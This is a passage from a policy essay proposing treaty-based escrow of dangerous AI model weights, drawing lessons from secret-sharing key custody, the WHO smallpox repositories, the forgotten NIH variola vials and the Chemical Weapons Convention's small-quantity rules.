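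Governments could also seize shares. If enough holders lived in one country, its police could quickly seize enough shares to reconstruct the key. A treaty should therefore keep the number of shares each country could obtain below the threshold, counting both holders on its territory and holders abroad whom it could pressure.

Theft becomes more likely the longer escrow lasts. Suppose a thief has a 2 per cent chance each year of stealing the key from a single holder. Over 20 years the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. If five holders each have a share and face the same risk independently, the chance that thieves obtain at least three shares is still about 21 per cent.

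Shamir described a remedy in which the holders replace all their shares with new ones, using a different random curve, without changing the key. Shares from different curves do not fit together, so a thief who steals one share this year and two more next year cannot recover the key. If the holders did this every year, the 20-year risk in the example would fall from 21 per cent to about 0.16 per cent. They would have to destroy the old shares each time, because any three from the same year would still reveal the key. The lower figure also depends on the thefts being unrelated, whereas one flaw in a common storage device could expose every share at once.

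### The smallpox repositories

Smallpox is the nearest precedent for keeping something dangerous under international supervision. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and its member states agreed to confine the remaining virus, called variola, to two laboratories. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the other is VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk. The United States and Russia each keep their own stock. The WHO inspects the laboratories but does not hold the virus, so this is closer to supervised possession than to escrow.

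The laboratories were supposed to keep the smallpox virus only temporarily, but they still had it in 2026. According to WHO, member states decided in 1996 to have the stocks destroyed in June 1999, then postponed this to allow more research. In 2002 the World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* resolution authorised "further, temporary, retention" and set no new date for destruction until the research allowed members to agree on one. At a later assembly, about 20 countries demanded immediate destruction. Dawn quoted an Iranian envoy who complained that 30 years had passed since members agreed to keep the virus.

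The 2002 resolution made delay easy because the virus stays unless members agree to destroy it. An escrow treaty could reverse this by setting a date on which the holders must destroy their shares unless the parties vote to keep them. The holders might still refuse, but the parties could not extend the arrangement by failing to agree.

WHO has inspected the two laboratories, but not always on schedule. A 2007 resolution requires it to inspect both every two years, according to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no inspection of VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. The COVID-19 pandemic probably explains much of that gap. Inspectors returned to VECTOR in November 2025 and to Atlanta the following spring, where WHO (2026) found nothing that needed immediate correction.

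A WHO committee also votes each year on all work with the live virus, as Hutson explains in *Report on work with live variola virus*. WHO says that between 2020 and 2023 the programme included sequencing the genomes of dozens of stored samples and improving diagnostic tests. Critics doubt that such work justifies the risk. The physician Gareth Williams, quoted in The Scientist's *Time to Destroy Remaining Smallpox Virus?*, argued that the intact virus had contributed little to science in 30 years and could escape.

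Research has also made destroying the smallpox virus less final. Scientists have published the genomes of many strains, and The Scientist reports that Inger Damon, who led the CDC's smallpox research, and her colleagues thought synthetic biology might have made it impossible to destroy the virus for good. Rebuilding a virus from its genome would still take a laboratory and rare skills.

### The forgotten vials

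On 1 July 2014, a scientist clearing out a cold storage room at the National Institutes of Health in Bethesda, Maryland, before his laboratory moved, found 12 cardboard boxes that were not his. They held 327 glass vials, four labelled "variola" and two "alastrim", a milder form of smallpox. The CDC confirmed overnight that variola DNA was present, and two of the six vials contained live virus, according to Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH*.

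The laboratory belonged to the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency's review, FDA (2016), dated the vials to between about 1946 and 1964, before the building went up in 1968. The reviewers could not establish who had made the vials or brought them there. Several laboratories shared the room, but nobody was responsible for everything in it. The agency had not made a complete inventory in 1980, when other laboratories were giving up their virus, or in 2003, when new American rules on dangerous pathogens took effect.

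The United States had no apparent reason to hide six old vials of smallpox, since it lawfully held a much larger stock in Atlanta, but its account of its holdings was incomplete for 34 years. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake with a checkpoint on a shared drive, particularly if the engineer who saved it had left. Escrow would not reveal the forgotten checkpoint, because it would protect only the copy that the developer handed over.

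A better inventory might not have been enough either. In *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH* (Reardon, 2014), the virologist Peter Jahrling says that "you could lock down and count every ampoule and still not find it", because disorganised scientists might have left samples in unexpected places. After the discovery, the FDA searched all its storage areas, including those where it expected to find nothing. Inspectors looking for stray weights should likewise search all storage, including where they expect to find none.

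The officials handled the vials well once they had secured them. The CDC and the FBI investigated together, and in February 2015 the CDC destroyed the six smallpox vials while WHO officials watched. Reardon also reports that scientists who made such finds in the past would probably have just sterilised the vials. That would have been safe, but it would have left outsiders with no record, as Iraq's secret destruction did. A treaty should therefore promise not to punish developers who promptly report forgotten copies.

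### Small quantities under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets states keep small amounts of what it bans, since researchers need nerve agent to test masks, detectors and antidotes. The rules for the most strictly controlled chemicals, known as Schedule 1, are in Part VI of the Verification Annex, which appears in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A state may hold these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It may never have more than one tonne in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. The yearly limit includes chemicals withdrawn from old weapons stocks, so a state could lawfully keep a little of what it was destroying.

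The rules become lighter as the quantities get smaller.

| Where a state makes the chemicals | Yearly limit | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility | 1 tonne, within the national total | Declarations, inspections and on-site instruments |
| One other facility for protective work | 10 kilograms | Declarations, inspections and on-site instruments |
| Other approved research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities | 10 kilograms each | Declarations, inspections and on-site instruments |
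| Research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratories | Under 100 grams each | None under these rules |

The Annex also limits the equipment at the small-scale facility. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. A state that wanted to rebuild an arsenal there would have to replace the equipment, which inspectors could notice. A state may send the chemicals only to another party to the Convention, normally with 30 days' notice to the OPCW, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country.

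These exceptions are tolerable because one tonne is only about a 40,000th of the stockpile Russia declared. The same fraction of the example model would be a 25-megabyte fragment that nobody could run, so a treaty cannot make a retained model safe by limiting how much of it a state keeps.

The limits on reaction vessels are a more useful precedent, because they restrict what a state can do with the material it holds. A treaty could similarly allow researchers to run an escrowed model only on one isolated server, with inspectors controlling what went in and out. Since a model running on even one server could do serious harm, the key holders would have to approve each experiment before releasing the key, much as the WHO committee votes on work with live smallpox. They would also have to wipe the server before anyone removed it from the room.
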